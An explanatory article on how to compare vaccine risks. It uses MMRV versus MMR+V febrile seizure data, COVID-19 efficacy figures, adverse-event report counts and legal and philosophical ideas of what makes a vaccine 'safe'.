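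The number needed to harm is awkward here. The estimate of 1.3 extra seizures per 10,000 toddlers equals one extra seizure per 7,700, but the interval runs from 4.5 fewer seizures per 10,000 to 7.0 more. The ends of that interval correspond to one seizure prevented per 2,200 toddlers and one caused per 1,400. The interval also includes a difference of zero, where the number needed to harm is infinite, which Colnet and colleagues count among the measure's drawbacks. When a study can't rule out zero, the risk difference with its interval is easier to understand.

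Larger datasets narrow the range. Su cited a 2021 review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical studies. The review combined five cohort studies comparing MMRV with MMR+V, four of them on first doses. The relative risk was 1.98 (1.69 to 2.33) within 7 to 10 days and 1.31 (1.19 to 1.45) within 42 days, so the ratio was again lower over the longer window. However, the review that gives Merck's unrounded interval also describes a matched cohort study in which the risk in days 5 to 12 was three to four times as high after MMRV as after MMR with or without a separate chickenpox shot.

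Randomized trials, usually the strongest evidence, found no significant difference in febrile seizures. A 2015 review that Su summarized covered 31 of these trials, with about 40,000 participants. This is not good evidence that MMRV and MMR+V carry equal risk, because such events can be too rare for trials to detect, as *Combination Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccine in Healthy Children* explains. Before licensing, 4,497 toddlers received MMRV in trials and 2,038 received MMR+V. At the rates in the Datalink study, about four febrile seizures would be expected in the MMRV group during the peak days and one in the MMR+V group. These numbers are too small to distinguish a doubling of risk from chance, so CDC and Merck later turned to medical records.

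### Fever, rash and seizures

The trials could detect a difference in fever. Within six weeks of a first dose, 21.5% of toddlers who had MMRV had a temperature of 102°F or higher, or one their parents reported as abnormal, compared with 14.9% of those who had MMR+V. The trials also found more measles-like rashes after MMRV.

| Event | MMRV | MMR+V | Relative risk | Extra events per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
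| Fever, days 0–42 | 21.5% | 14.9% | 1.4 | 660 |
| Measles-like rash, days 0–42 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.4 | about 100 |
| Febrile seizure, days 7–10 | 0.085% | 0.042% | 2.0 | 4.3 |

Compared with MMR+V, MMRV has a higher relative risk for seizures than for fevers, but the risk difference is about 150 times as large for fevers. There is one extra fever for every 15 toddlers given MMRV instead, and one extra seizure for every 2,300.

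The relative risks for seizures and fever differ partly because they were measured over different periods. Over the same six weeks as the fever figures, the relative risk for seizures is 1.5, about the same as for fever. The risk differences are still far apart over six weeks, with the 660 for fever more than 100 times the 6.2 for seizures. A newspaper that reported "doubles the risk of seizures but raises the risk of fever by only 44%" would be comparing seizures during a four-day peak with fever over six weeks.

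Both measures count events regardless of severity, so a fever that a parent treats at home counts as much as a convulsion that ends in an emergency room. The three rows add up to 764 extra events per 10,000, and seizures make up about half of one percent of them. Few parents would accept that total as a summary. Marin and colleagues report that parents generally consider a febrile seizure more severe than physicians do.

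Accounting for severity can reverse a ranking. In the Datalink study, 6% of the children who had a febrile seizure in days 7 to 10 after MMRV were hospitalized, compared with 17% after MMR+V. Multiplying these shares by the seizure rates gives about 0.5 seizures leading to hospitalization per 10,000 toddlers after MMRV and 0.7 after MMR+V. If only these seizures counted, MMRV would rank as slightly safer.

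This is probably not because seizures after MMRV are milder. Klein and colleagues say the reason is unclear, but suggest that doctors may have become less inclined to hospitalize these children over the years of the study, as they learned that measles vaccines can cause febrile seizures. Most of the MMRV children had their shots toward the end of that period. The numbers are also tiny. Still, the example shows how much both the relative and the absolute difference depend on which event researchers choose to count.

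### When a small difference hides a real effect

People who see only the relative risk may be too alarmed by MMRV. Others made the opposite mistake during the COVID-19 pandemic, taking a small absolute difference in risk as proof that the vaccines hardly worked.

Researchers usually report a vaccine's benefit as the relative risk reduction, which is 1 minus the relative risk and is also called vaccine efficacy. For benefits, the risk difference is called the absolute risk reduction, and the number needed to treat, or to vaccinate, replaces the number needed to harm. *Considerations in Understanding Vaccine Effectiveness* calculates these measures for Pfizer's trial, in which 162 of 18,325 people in the placebo group and 8 of 18,198 in the vaccinated group developed COVID-19. The relative risk reduction was about 95%, the absolute risk reduction was 0.84 percentage points, and the number needed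 to vaccinate was 119.

In April 2021, an article in *The Lancet Microbe*, a sister journal of *The Lancet*, gave the relative and absolute risk reductions for five COVID-19 vaccines and argued that journals should report both, according to Full Fact's *Covid-19 vaccines are very effective*. Some social media users treated the absolute figures as a scandal. AAP FactCheck's *Muddled-up data misleads on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy* (2021) examined a Facebook post from late May that presented absolute reductions of 0.84% to 1.3% as the vaccines' real efficacy and accused the companies of deceiving everyone. Piero Olliaro, who co-wrote the article, responded to such claims by telling Reuters that "these vaccines are good public health interventions", according to Full Fact's *The Lancet didn’t say Covid-19 vaccines are only 1% effective*.

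The Facebook post ignored the upper limit on the 0.84 figure. Only 0.88% of the placebo group caught COVID-19 during the trial, so a vaccine that prevented every case would have had an absolute risk reduction of 0.88 points. The placebo group's risk was low because the trial's length and the amount of circulating virus were limited. The Conversation gives the simpler example of a vaccine that blocks half of all infections. It reduces the risk by 5 points where 10% of people would otherwise be infected, and by half a point where 1% would be. At a base rate of 10%, Pfizer's vaccine, with its 95% relative reduction, would have cut the risk by 9.5 points, and the number needed to vaccinate would have been about 11.

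The mistake appears in academic journals too. *Toxicological Vulnerabilities and Emerging Safety Signals in Modified mRNA Vaccine Technology*, a review article, divides the same 162 and 8 cases by a larger count of trial participants, gets an absolute reduction of 0.7%, and calls it "a very marginal gain". Among 100 million people with the same risk as the placebo group, that reduction would prevent 700,000 cases of illness. The reduction is also more than 16 times the extra risk of a febrile seizure from MMRV, which is 0.043 percentage points. Anyone who dismisses the reduction because it is small would also have to dismiss the seizure risk, or explain why a seizure is so much worse than a case of the illness.

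Brown (2022), in *Relative risk reduction*, defends the absolute measure on more general grounds, arguing that the relative one obscures how large a reduction is and so misinforms the public. Brown has a point, since people can't tell from "95% effective" how likely they were to fall ill, and a parent can't tell from "doubles the risk" how likely a seizure was. But Brown also calls the absolute reduction a more precise and reliable measure of a vaccine's efficacy, which is hard to accept because the figure for an unchanged vaccine can rise tenfold when an outbreak grows.

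Dear Pandemic's *What is the difference between absolute risk and relative risk* is a useful test of Brown's view because it begins by agreeing with it. It says that readers usually want the absolute reduction and that drug companies advertise the relative one because it sounds better. It then makes an exception for vaccine efficacy, since the risk of infection varies with people's health, their exposure and how much virus is spreading locally. It adds that a small reduction in the risk of something as bad as death can be very important.

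In a longer trial of the COVID-19 vaccine, the absolute reduction in risk would have been larger and, as long as protection held up, the relative reduction would have been about the same, because the vaccine prevents a share of whatever infections occur. With MMRV, a longer follow-up period leaves the risk difference about the same but shrinks the relative risk, because the vaccine adds a fixed number of seizures to those that would occur anyway.

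Colnet and colleagues describe the same split with a model based on Russian roulette, in which a harmful treatment adds its own chance of the event to the chance a person already had. The survival ratio, which is the share of treated people who avoid the event divided by the share of untreated people who do, then stays constant. For an event as rare as a febrile seizure, a constant survival ratio is almost the same as a constant risk difference. For a beneficial treatment, their model supports using the relative risk. In practice, the added chance can still differ between children, as it probably does for those with a family history of seizures.

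### Which figure to use, and what neither can settle

Researchers looking for a side effect have good reason to start with the relative risk in a short window. If the risk doubles only on the days when vaccine virus multiplies, differences between the groups of children are unlikely to explain it, because sicker children or more cautious doctors would raise the count on other days too. A parent choosing between two vaccines needs the risk difference, which is how much the choice changes the child's chance of a seizure. An official planning for a whole country also needs the risk difference, to estimate the number of extra cases. For every million toddlers who get MMRV instead of MMR+V, there would be about 430 more febrile seizures. A doctor advising the family of a child at higher risk needs the relative risk and an estimate of that child's own baseline risk.

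Colnet and colleagues cite two 1992 studies in which even physicians' willingness to treat depended on whether they saw the benefit in relative or absolute terms. Later experiments have tested many other formats. Giving both the relative and absolute figures, with the base rate and the time window, makes it much harder to mislead.

Neither the relative risk nor the risk difference shows whether a vaccine meets a safety threshold. The relative risk leaves out how high either risk is, and the risk difference leaves out the risk that both vaccines share. For example, the seizure rate after separate MMR and varicella vaccines (MMR+V) includes some seizures that the MMR vaccine causes.

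A limit on acceptable risk also needs a time window. Under the invented limit of 10 events per 10,000 from the earlier table, MMRV passes in days 7 to 10, with 8.5 febrile seizures per 10,000 in the Datalink study. Over days 0 to 30 in Merck's study, both MMRV, with 14 per 10,000, and MMR+V, with 13, exceed the limit. Most of those seizures were unrelated to either vaccine, so a sensible limit should also specify whether it covers every adverse event or only those the vaccine causes.

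People have drawn different conclusions from much the same figures, as ACIP did in 2009 and 2025. The expert panel in *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* considered the doubled risk and still advocated MMRV as a first dose for young children because it judged that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

Marin and colleagues describe the same kind of disagreement among 82 mothers in Kirkland, Washington, and New York City, all of whom expected their children to get most or all of the recommended vaccines. After reading about the seizure risk and discussing both options, 41% said they would accept MMRV for the first dose if their pediatrician recommended it, and 31% said they would refuse. Those who would refuse were unwilling to accept any more risk than MMR+V carries, however small the difference.

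## The comparison group: another vaccine, no vaccine or the disease

The mothers who would refuse MMRV used the risk of MMR+V as their baseline. Head-to-head studies use the same baseline, so they can't show how large that risk is. The difference could be 4.3 febrile seizures per 10,000 toddlers whether MMR+V caused none or 100 per 10,000.

To find out how much risk either vaccine adds, researchers need to compare vaccinated children with children who have had neither vaccine, or with the same children on days when the vaccine isn't causing fever. To judge whether vaccination is worth its risks, they also need to know what harm the diseases do.

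### From no vaccine to MMRV

In September 2025, Su gave ACIP the figures for the missing steps but did not combine them. In a study of about 137,000 children under seven who had MMR, the risk of a febrile seizure 8 to 14 days later was 2.83 times that in unvaccinated children, or about one extra seizure per 3,000 to 4,000 children. Researchers who studied about 35,000 toddlers after varicella vaccine found no increase in febrile seizures over 30 days once they adjusted for MMR given at the same time. The varicella shot seems to add little or no risk, so the risk after MMR+V should be close to that after MMR alone.

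| Step | Children | Days after vaccination | Extra febrile seizures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no vaccine to MMR | Under 7 years | 8–14 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| From MMR to MMR+V | 12–23 months | 0–30 | No increase found |
| From MMR+V to MMRV | 12–23 months | 7–10 | 4.3 |
| From no vaccine to MMRV | Mixed | Mixed | About 7 |

The last row means roughly one extra seizure for every 1,400 toddlers who get MMRV instead of no vaccine. The figure is rough because it adds results from studies of different children over different periods. The MMR study included children well past the age when febrile seizures are most common, and its estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of 1.44 to 5.55. That range corresponds to from less than one extra seizure per 10,000 children to six or more.

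Vaccine Safety Datalink data on toddlers of one age from a single period provide a check on the figures in the table. Seizures after MMR+V were 4.0 times as frequent on days 7 to 10 as on other days. The rate over those four days was 4.2 per 10,000, so the rate over four ordinary days would be about 1 per 10,000. Subtracting that leaves about 3 extra seizures per 10,000 after MMR+V and about 7.5 after MMRV, close to the figures in the table. These estimates may be slightly high, because the researchers had searched for the days on which seizures clustered most.

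On either calculation, MMR+V carries about 40% of the extra febrile seizure risk of MMRV, so parents who choose separate shots avoid a little over half of the seizures that MMRV would cause.

Febrile seizures are common without any vaccine. According to the CDC minutes, 200 to 400 of every 10,000 children (2 to 4%) have had at least one by age five. Giving MMRV to all 10,000 instead of no vaccine would add about 7 seizures. The number of children who ever have one would rise by less than that, since some of the children affected would have had a febrile seizure at another time anyway.

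Levi told the committee that seizures after a vaccine might differ biologically from seizures after a virus, and questioned whether the two should be counted together. Levi said health agencies should investigate the mechanisms and follow the children for longer. Meissner replied that febrile seizures are well defined: they involve the whole body, last less than 15 minutes and do not recur within 24 hours. Neither cited a study that compared the two kinds directly. The high background rate gives parents a sense of scale, but it doesn't make the extra seizures from a vaccine acceptable, even if the two kinds are identical.

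MMRV's risks can also be compared with the harm done by the diseases it prevents. Before there was a measles vaccine, measles put an estimated 48,000 Americans in the hospital each year and killed 400 to 500. If 4 million toddlers, somewhat more than the number of babies born in the United States in a year, all got MMRV instead of no vaccine, they would have about 2,800 extra febrile seizures (7 per 10,000), most of them brief. MMRV also protects against rubella. In the epidemic of 1964 to 1965, about 11,000 pregnant women lost their babies and 20,000 babies were born with congenital rubella syndrome, which can cause deafness and heart defects.

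Those figures suit a government deciding whether to vaccinate a whole population. They overstate the danger to one unvaccinated American toddler today, because most other children are vaccinated and measles stopped spreading continuously in the country in 2000. That toddler's risk rises when local vaccination rates fall or outbreaks occur. CDC staff described measles activity as elevated in September 2025, and a Merck representative told the committee that vaccination among kindergartners had fallen below the 95% needed to keep measles from spreading.

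The diseases matter to the choice between MMRV and MMR+V only if one option leaves more children unprotected. Levi preferred separate shots, provided just as many children would get them. Kulldorff asked whether fewer injections would raise coverage more than parents' alarm at the extra seizures would lower it, and CDC staff had no data on this. Head-to-head seizure studies can't show it either, because their MMR+V groups include only children who received both shots and so leave out any toddler who had MMR but never came back for the varicella vaccine.

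### The placebo question

Evelyn Griffin, another member who joined for the September meeting, asked whether anyone had tested MMRV against "a trustworthy saline placebo". Su said that most studies compared MMRV with MMR+V, but that he would need to follow up to answer definitively. Griffin objected that this comparison introduced confounding and made the risk hard to interpret, and suggested a placebo trial among families who had already decided against vaccination.

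Confounding means that the groups differ in something other than the vaccine, such as age, that also affects their risk. Random assignment largely removes it, and several trials had randomly assigned toddlers to MMRV or MMR+V. Griffin's difficulty was instead that both groups had received measles vaccine, so the trials couldn't show the effects of measles vaccine itself.

Two CDC vaccine specialists, Marin and Oliver, replied that families in a placebo trial would have to accept random assignment. Marin added that the children of parents who avoid vaccines may differ from other children, for instance because they reacted badly to an earlier shot, which would bias a simple comparison with vaccinated children. If these parents agreed to random assignment, the comparison would be fair within the trial, though the result might not apply to other families. But parents who have already refused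 a vaccine have little reason to accept an even chance of getting it. Oliver was concerned that children given the placebo would have no protection during a period of elevated measles activity.

FDA guidance on choosing control groups partly supports both sides. It describes placebo-controlled trials as the best way to separate a drug's adverse effects from illnesses that would have occurred anyway. It also describes a placebo as generally inappropriate when an existing treatment is known to prevent death or irreversible harm. One exception is when the standard treatment is so toxic that many patients have refused it. Griffin's proposal resembles that exception because many parents refuse these vaccines, but a few brief seizures per 10,000 children are hard to describe as severe toxicity.

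Griffin then said that the public would welcome observational studies of vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and later acknowledged the ethical limits of a placebo trial. The MMR study on Su's slides, with a relative risk of 2.83, was an observational study of this kind.

Hilary Blackburn asked why the trials had given MMR and varicella vaccine on the same day. Blackburn suspected that this might produce as many adverse events as MMRV and thought that spacing the shots at least 28 days apart would show the difference better. Marin explained that the trials tested whether one injection could replace two at the same visit, because that was the choice parents and doctors faced. This also applies to Griffin's complaint, since trials built around that choice didn't need a placebo group. In the Datalink, seizures clustered about as strongly after MMR alone (3.7 times the rate on other days) as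 after MMR+V (4.0 times), so the same-day varicella shot seems to make little difference.

Researchers in Denmark have since run a placebo-controlled trial of MMR. The protocol, *Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine at 6 months of age, immunology, and childhood morbidity*, describes a plan to randomly assign 6,500 six-month-old infants to MMR or to the vaccine's solvent alone. This was ethical because Danish children normally get their first MMR at 15 months and every child in the trial was due to get it then, so the placebo group lost no protection it would otherwise have had. *Measles-mumps-rubella-vaccination at 6 months of age induces measles-specific T cell responses* reports that reactions were no more common after MMR than after placebo.

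The trial partly addresses Griffin, but it provides little evidence about febrile seizures after MMRV. It tested a different vaccine in younger infants, only 47% of whom developed protective antibodies. With about 3,250 infants in each group, an extra risk of 3 per 10,000 would be expected to produce about one additional seizure. The trial was too small to detect such a difference, as were the trials before MMRV was licensed.

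If one toddler in 10,000 has a febrile seizure in any four ordinary days, a placebo trial would need roughly 13,000 toddlers per group for an 80% chance of detecting MMRV's effect on seizures on days 7 to 10. A trial of MMRV against MMR+V would need about 54,000 per group, because the difference in rates is smaller and seizures are more common in the comparison group. FDA's guidance also describes trials with three groups, here MMRV, MMR+V and placebo. Such a trial would compare the vaccines with each other and with no vaccine, but the ethical objection would remain.

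Kulldorff proposed varying the timing instead, for example by randomly assigning children to have MMR at 12 or 18 months. In the weeks after the first group's injection, the second group would serve as the unvaccinated comparison, and every child would eventually be vaccinated. However, the second group would go six more months without protection, and once both groups had been vaccinated, the trial could no longer detect effects that take years to appear.

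Researchers in Uganda randomly assigned infants to receive measles-rubella vaccine at 6 or 9 months. In *Preliminary safety data from a randomised trial of early versus standard timing*, they report local reactions in 21.2% of the 6-month group and 21.9% of the 9-month group. These figures compare vaccination at two ages, so they don't show the risk compared with no vaccine. The same design could show that if researchers counted events in both groups over the same weeks, before the 9-month group was vaccinated. All the measles cases recorded by the time of the analysis were in the 6-month group, which suggests that the earlier dose may protect less well.

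### Comparing vaccines by counting reports

People often rank vaccines by counting reports of adverse events instead of using any of these studies. The United States collects such reports in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and Britain in its Yellow Card system. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, citing the number of VAERS reports as proof of harm is an effective anti-vaccine strategy. The flaw in comparing these counts is that a vaccine given to more people will usually have more reports.

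Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009), in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety*, explain that such systems count events but don't record how many people had the vaccine, so nobody can calculate a risk from the reports alone. Suppose outside records supply the number of doses for two vaccines given to adults. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
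|---|---|---|
| Doses | 8 million | 1 million |
| Reports | 400 | 100 |
| Reports per million doses | 50 | 100 |
| Reports per million doses, under 65 | 20 | 20 |
| Reports per million doses, 65 and over | 120 | 120 |

Vaccine A has four times as many reports as vaccine B but half the rate. Someone who compared only the counts would wrongly conclude that A was riskier. Health officials saw a similar mistake when people counted COVID-19 infections among the vaccinated without accounting for how many people were vaccinated. In an example from North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Base Rate Fallacy*, two of 80 vaccinated people and two of 20 unvaccinated people catch a disease. The counts are equal, but the unvaccinated have four times the risk.

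Dividing by doses doesn't make the comparison fair if the two vaccines went to people of different ages. In the table, the vaccines have identical rates within each age group, but vaccine B's overall rate is twice as high because 80% of its doses went to people aged 65 or over, compared with 30% of vaccine A's. Older people have more of these events whichever vaccine they get. This confounding by age can make one of two equally safe vaccines look riskier.

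Publicity can make reports of harm more common for one vaccine than another even when the risks are the same. People report only some of the events that follow vaccination, and they report more once a possible problem is in the news. Black and colleagues warn that a single report on the first day of a campaign could set off a spate of similar ones. If doctors normally report one event in ten but report one in five after a week of headlines about vaccine B, its reports will double even if no more events occur. After September 2025, American parents had more reason to report a seizure after MMRV than one after MMR+V, so a later rise in MMRV reports would be weak evidence of a higher risk.

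### Events that would have happened anyway

Even complete reporting would capture many events that no vaccine caused. Black and colleagues wrote shortly after the start of the 2009 influenza pandemic, when governments were preparing to vaccinate enormous numbers of people, and calculated how many illnesses would follow vaccination by coincidence. In Britain, about 1.87 people per 100,000 develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, each year. If 10 million people have a vaccine and researchers watch them for six weeks, the expected number of cases is:

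**10,000,000 × (6 ÷ 52) × (1.87 ÷ 100,000) = about 21.5**

The calculation does not depend on the vaccine. By the same method, Black and colleagues expected about six sudden deaths among 10 million people within six weeks of vaccination, and 397 miscarriages among a million pregnant women within one day of vaccination. They thought the miscarriage figure was probably too high because it assumes that vaccination is spread evenly over pregnancy.

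Coincidences like these have disrupted vaccination before. Israel interrupted its influenza campaign in 2006 after four people died within 24 hours of a shot. All four were at high risk of sudden death because of their age and illnesses. Later analyses estimated that 20 deaths would be expected within 24 hours of vaccination by chance alone.

In a comparison of two vaccines, the number of coincidental events after each one depends on how many doses were given. If neither of the invented vaccines A and B could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, about 17 cases would still occur within six weeks of A's 8 million doses and about two after B's 1 million. A newspaper could accurately report eight times as many cases after A, even though the rate per dose was the same.

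The number of cases expected by coincidence depends on the background rate used to calculate it. In Finland, Black and colleagues found yearly rates of Guillain-Barré syndrome and related disorders ranging from 0.18 per 100,000 among boys under 18 to 10.13 among men of 65 and over. Among 10 million vaccine recipients, the lower rate would produce about two coincidental cases within six weeks of vaccination, and the higher rate more than 100. Finland's rates were also higher than those elsewhere, perhaps because nobody had checked the diagnoses in its hospital database.

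*Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested this kind of comparison on health records from several databases. Comparisons with unadjusted background rates caught most real effects, but in some scenarios up to 100% of the tests on harmless pairings of vaccine and event gave false alarms. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the background rate from a health care visit, brought false alarms down to about half. Background rates are therefore useful for early warning and for showing that a handful of cases may be nothing unusual, but they are a poor basis for ranking two vaccines.

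### Pfizer and Moderna in US veterans

A careful head-to-head study tries to remove these errors by choosing comparable people and following all of them. In 2022, a team led by Harvard researchers published a study that compared the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines this way. They used electronic records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which capture events whether or not anybody reports them to VAERS. They matched each Pfizer recipient with a Moderna recipient who had similar risk factors, 433,672 people in all, and estimated their risks over 38 weeks from the first dose.

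Pfizer recipients had more of four kinds of event, as CIDRAP's *Moderna COVID-19 vaccine's safety slightly bests Pfizer's* reports:

| Event over 38 weeks | Relative risk, Pfizer against Moderna | Extra events per 10,000 Pfizer recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Ischemic stroke | 1.17 | 10.9 (1.9 to 17.4) |
| Heart attack | 1.32 | 14.8 (7.9 to 21.8) |
| Other blood clots | 1.20 | 11.3 (3.4 to 17.7) |
| Kidney injury | 1.16 | 17.1 (8.8 to 30.2) |

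For heart attacks, the two figures together imply about 61 per 10,000 after Pfizer's vaccine and 46 after Moderna's. The veterans in the study had a median age of 69, and people of that age have heart attacks without any vaccine. The study had no unvaccinated group, so it can't show how many of these heart attacks, if any, the vaccines caused.

The gap could arise without either vaccine causing harm, because COVID-19 can lead to clots, strokes and heart attacks. If Moderna's vaccine prevents more infections, its recipients will have fewer of these events, and the vaccine will look safer because it works better. Earlier research in veterans had found Moderna's vaccine slightly more effective. The Harvard-led team tried to leave out events related to COVID-19, but said it could not rule out that differences in effectiveness explained the gap. Including those events widened the gap in pneumonia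 from 5.9 extra cases per 10,000 Pfizer recipients, which could be due to chance, to 20.9.

The timing also fits this explanation fairly well. In the first 14 days, the two groups had similar risks. By day 42, about a sixth of the way through the study, Pfizer recipients had 1.8 extra blood clots per 10,000, about a sixth of the final gap, and 3.8 extra kidney injuries per 10,000, a little over a fifth of the final gap. These gaps seem to have widened steadily over months, whereas the extra seizures after MMRV come almost entirely in the first two weeks. Heart rhythm problems were an exception, with 7.5 extra cases per 10,000 by day 42. That could be an early effect of the vaccine or a chance result among the many kinds of event the team examined.

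Matching can balance only recorded characteristics, so the groups may still have differed in unmeasured ways. The results also apply best to people like those in the study, 93% of whom were men. They provide little evidence about young men, for whom the main concern has been myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Moderna's vaccine.

*Comparative Risks of Potential Adverse Events Following COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (Harris, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison among 6.4 million Americans aged 66 or over for 28 days after the first dose. The age problem in the invented table also appeared in this study. Of the people who had Pfizer's vaccine, 7.2% were 90 or older and 6.8% were frail, compared with 5.2% and 5.1% of those who had Moderna's. As the researchers adjusted for more of these differences, the gaps between the vaccines shrank.

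After full adjustment, Moderna recipients had a 4% lower risk of a blood clot in the lungs, or about 9 fewer cases per 100,000 people (confidence interval 1 to 16). They also had a 14% lower risk of a COVID-19 diagnosis. Harris and colleagues suggest that better protection against the disease may explain the difference in adverse events.

Neither team concluded that Pfizer's vaccine was unsafe. VA (2022) put the gaps among veterans at less than two-tenths of one percent and quoted Arin Madenci, one of the researchers, who would "highly recommend either vaccine". Madenci's reason was that adverse events after both vaccines were rare compared with the health risks of catching COVID-19, a comparison that the head-to-head figures could not provide.

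## When a vaccine counts as unsafe, and what a safer alternative changes

Madenci recommended both COVID-19 vaccines without relying on the difference between them. Such a difference also isn't enough to call a vaccine unsafe, which requires a limit on acceptable harm and a reason to think the vaccine exceeds it.

### "Relative freedom from harmful effect"

The FDA licenses vaccines as biological products. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines the safety of such a product as "relative freedom from harmful effect to persons affected, directly or indirectly". This definition applies when the product is used prudently, and it takes into account the kind of product and the recipient's health.

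In the definition of safety, "relative" seems to mean "not total" rather than "compared with another vaccine". The definition mentions no other product, and the next two definitions support this reading. Sterility is freedom from live contaminating microorganisms, while purity is "relative freedom" from extraneous matter. The drafters seem to have left "relative" out where they wanted none of something and included it where they could tolerate a little.

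The definition also takes the recipient's condition into account, so FDA can accept more harm from a drug for dying patients than from a vaccine for healthy toddlers. The word "indirectly" extends it to people who never had the product, such as a grandparent who catches a live vaccine virus from a baby. The definition contains no number, so someone still has to decide how much harm a product can cause and still count as safe.

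In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court considered what "safe" means in a case about benzene, a chemical in motor fuel and solvents that causes leukemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 without showing that anyone got leukemia at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

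The government argued that the law required little more of OSHA than rules reasonably calculated to produce a *safer* workplace. Four justices disagreed, holding that OSHA first had to find existing workplaces unsafe and that "'safe' is not the equivalent of 'risk-free.'" They wrote that few people call it unsafe to drive a car or breathe city air, though both carry some risk. In their view, a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. OSHA had made a comparative claim, that 1 part per million is safer than 10, but the law required a finding that 10 is unsafe.

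The justices illustrated "significant" with two examples. If the odds of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water are one in a billion, the risk clearly isn't significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapors will be fatal, a reasonable person might well think it is. They left the millionfold range between those odds to OSHA's judgment. An industry witness had estimated that under the old limit, at most two of 30,000 workers would die every six years, or one in 15,000, which falls within that range.

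A risk limit is of little use unless it specifies the harm as well as the odds. MMRV causes roughly one extra febrile seizure for every 1,400 toddlers vaccinated, compared with no vaccine. That is close to the justices' figure of one in a thousand, but they were writing about deaths.

The ruling has less authority than the quotation suggests. Only four of the nine justices signed that passage, and four others dissented. William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote against the benzene rule, but his reason was that Congress had given OSHA no indication of where on the continuum of relative safety to set the limit. The case also concerned workplaces and doesn't bind FDA. Its reasoning is still hard to reject, since even OSHA didn't fully follow its own no-risk policy. It excused employers from monitoring benzene levels below half a part per million, largely because the small benefit didn't justify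 the cost.

### Is any vaccine objectively unsafe?

In *Safety Engineering*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson writes that people often confuse absolute and relative safety, and that this commonly causes misunderstandings between experts and the public. Hansson adds that regulations and standards represent different levels of relative safety. A skeptic may ask whether any of these levels is correct.

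In days 7 to 10 after MMRV, toddlers have 8.5 febrile seizures per 10,000. People who disagree about whether the vaccine is safe can accept that rate, but no measurement can show whether it is too high. That depends on how bad a brief seizure is compared with a second injection, whether the parents chose the risk, and whether the child who bears the risk also gets the benefit. Calling MMRV unsafe may therefore seem to be a matter of taste.

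One reply is that the claim becomes factual once the speaker names a limit. MMRV meets the invented limit of 10 seizures per 10,000 in days 7 to 10, whether people think that limit is too lax or too strict. They can then argue about whether the limit is right.

Limits on acceptable risk depend partly on values, but that doesn't make every limit equally reasonable. A chickenpox vaccine that killed one toddler in ten would be unsafe by any defensible standard. The benzene opinion relies on the same idea when it calls some risks plainly acceptable and others plainly unacceptable. "Objectively unsafe" could sensibly mean that a vaccine's risk is above every defensible limit. MMRV is not unsafe in that sense, because a mother could reasonably accept or refuse its extra risk.

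Möller (2005) argues in *Analysing Safety* that safety can't simply be the inverse of risk, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate and safety also has to take account of gaps in knowledge. Möller concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is not possible and proposes an intersubjective one, based on shared knowledge. Suppose two vaccines have the same estimated rate of harm, but one estimate comes from a study of 500,000 children and the other from a study of 5,000. On an account like Möller's, the first vaccine is safer to use because its estimate is less uncertain.

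Levi made a similar argument to the committee in 2025. According to CDC's minutes, MMRV contains about seven times as much weakened chickenpox virus as the separate shot, because the combined vaccine produced too weak a response to chickenpox at the lower dose. Levi suggested that the higher dose might provoke a stronger immune reaction in some children. That is a fair reason to be less sure about MMRV, but it separates the two options less sharply than it may seem to, because MMR+V also causes febrile seizures. If such seizures do lasting harm, the ones after MMR+V presumably do too.

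How much evidence to require depends partly on values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a possible defect in an airplane engine. Scientists normally take more care to avoid false alarms than missed effects, but an airline should ground the plane if it suspects a defect, because a delayed flight does much less harm than a crash. ACIP acted similarly in February 2008, when it dropped its preference for MMRV based on early results.

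Risk is still more than a matter of opinion. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a person is uncertain whether grass snakes are poisonous, but runs no risk of poisoning because grass snakes have no poison. Likewise, the seizure rates in the studies could be wrong only if there is a true rate.

### The argument from needless risk

The existence of MMR+V doesn't show where the limit on seizures should be. It can still be a good reason to stop giving MMRV. The best argument from "A is safer than B" to "B is unsafe" goes through that reason:

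1. A protects as well as B.
2. Clinics can get A as easily as B, and parents accept it as readily.
3. A carries less risk than B and has no drawback that makes up for the difference.
4. So anyone who gives B instead of A exposes a child to extra risk and gains nothing by it.
5. Nobody should expose a child to risk for nothing.
6. So nobody should give B when A is available.
7. So B is unsafe.

Steps 1 to 6 are a strong argument, and engineers already work this way. Hansson's *Safe Design* describes the recommended first step in safety engineering as minimizing the dangers inherent in a process, for instance by replacing a dangerous substance with a less dangerous one. Engineers prefer this to keeping the dangerous substance and sealing it in. A doctor could not justify choosing the riskier of two vaccines that differed only in risk.

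The problem is in step 7, which is about B alone, whereas steps 1 to 6 establish what to do when A is available. The test is whether doctors should give B when A is unavailable. If they should, B is worse than A but not unsafe. If they should give nothing instead, B is unsafe regardless of how it compares with A.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Which bridge would you cross?* asks readers to imagine walking in the woods and coming to two bridges, the farther of which looks sturdier. On an ordinary day, most people would walk on to the sturdier bridge. If a bear were coming from that direction, they would take the nearer one, even though neither bridge had changed.

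Asking whether we would use a vaccine if we had to doesn't settle whether it is safe. People will cross a bridge they consider unsafe if the alternative is worse, firefighters accept risks that nobody would call safe, and patients accept toxic cancer drugs. A vaccine that passes this test is not too dangerous to use, but it may still carry more risk than people have in mind when they hear "safe". The test is still useful to parents because they need to know whether a vaccine is too dangerous to use.

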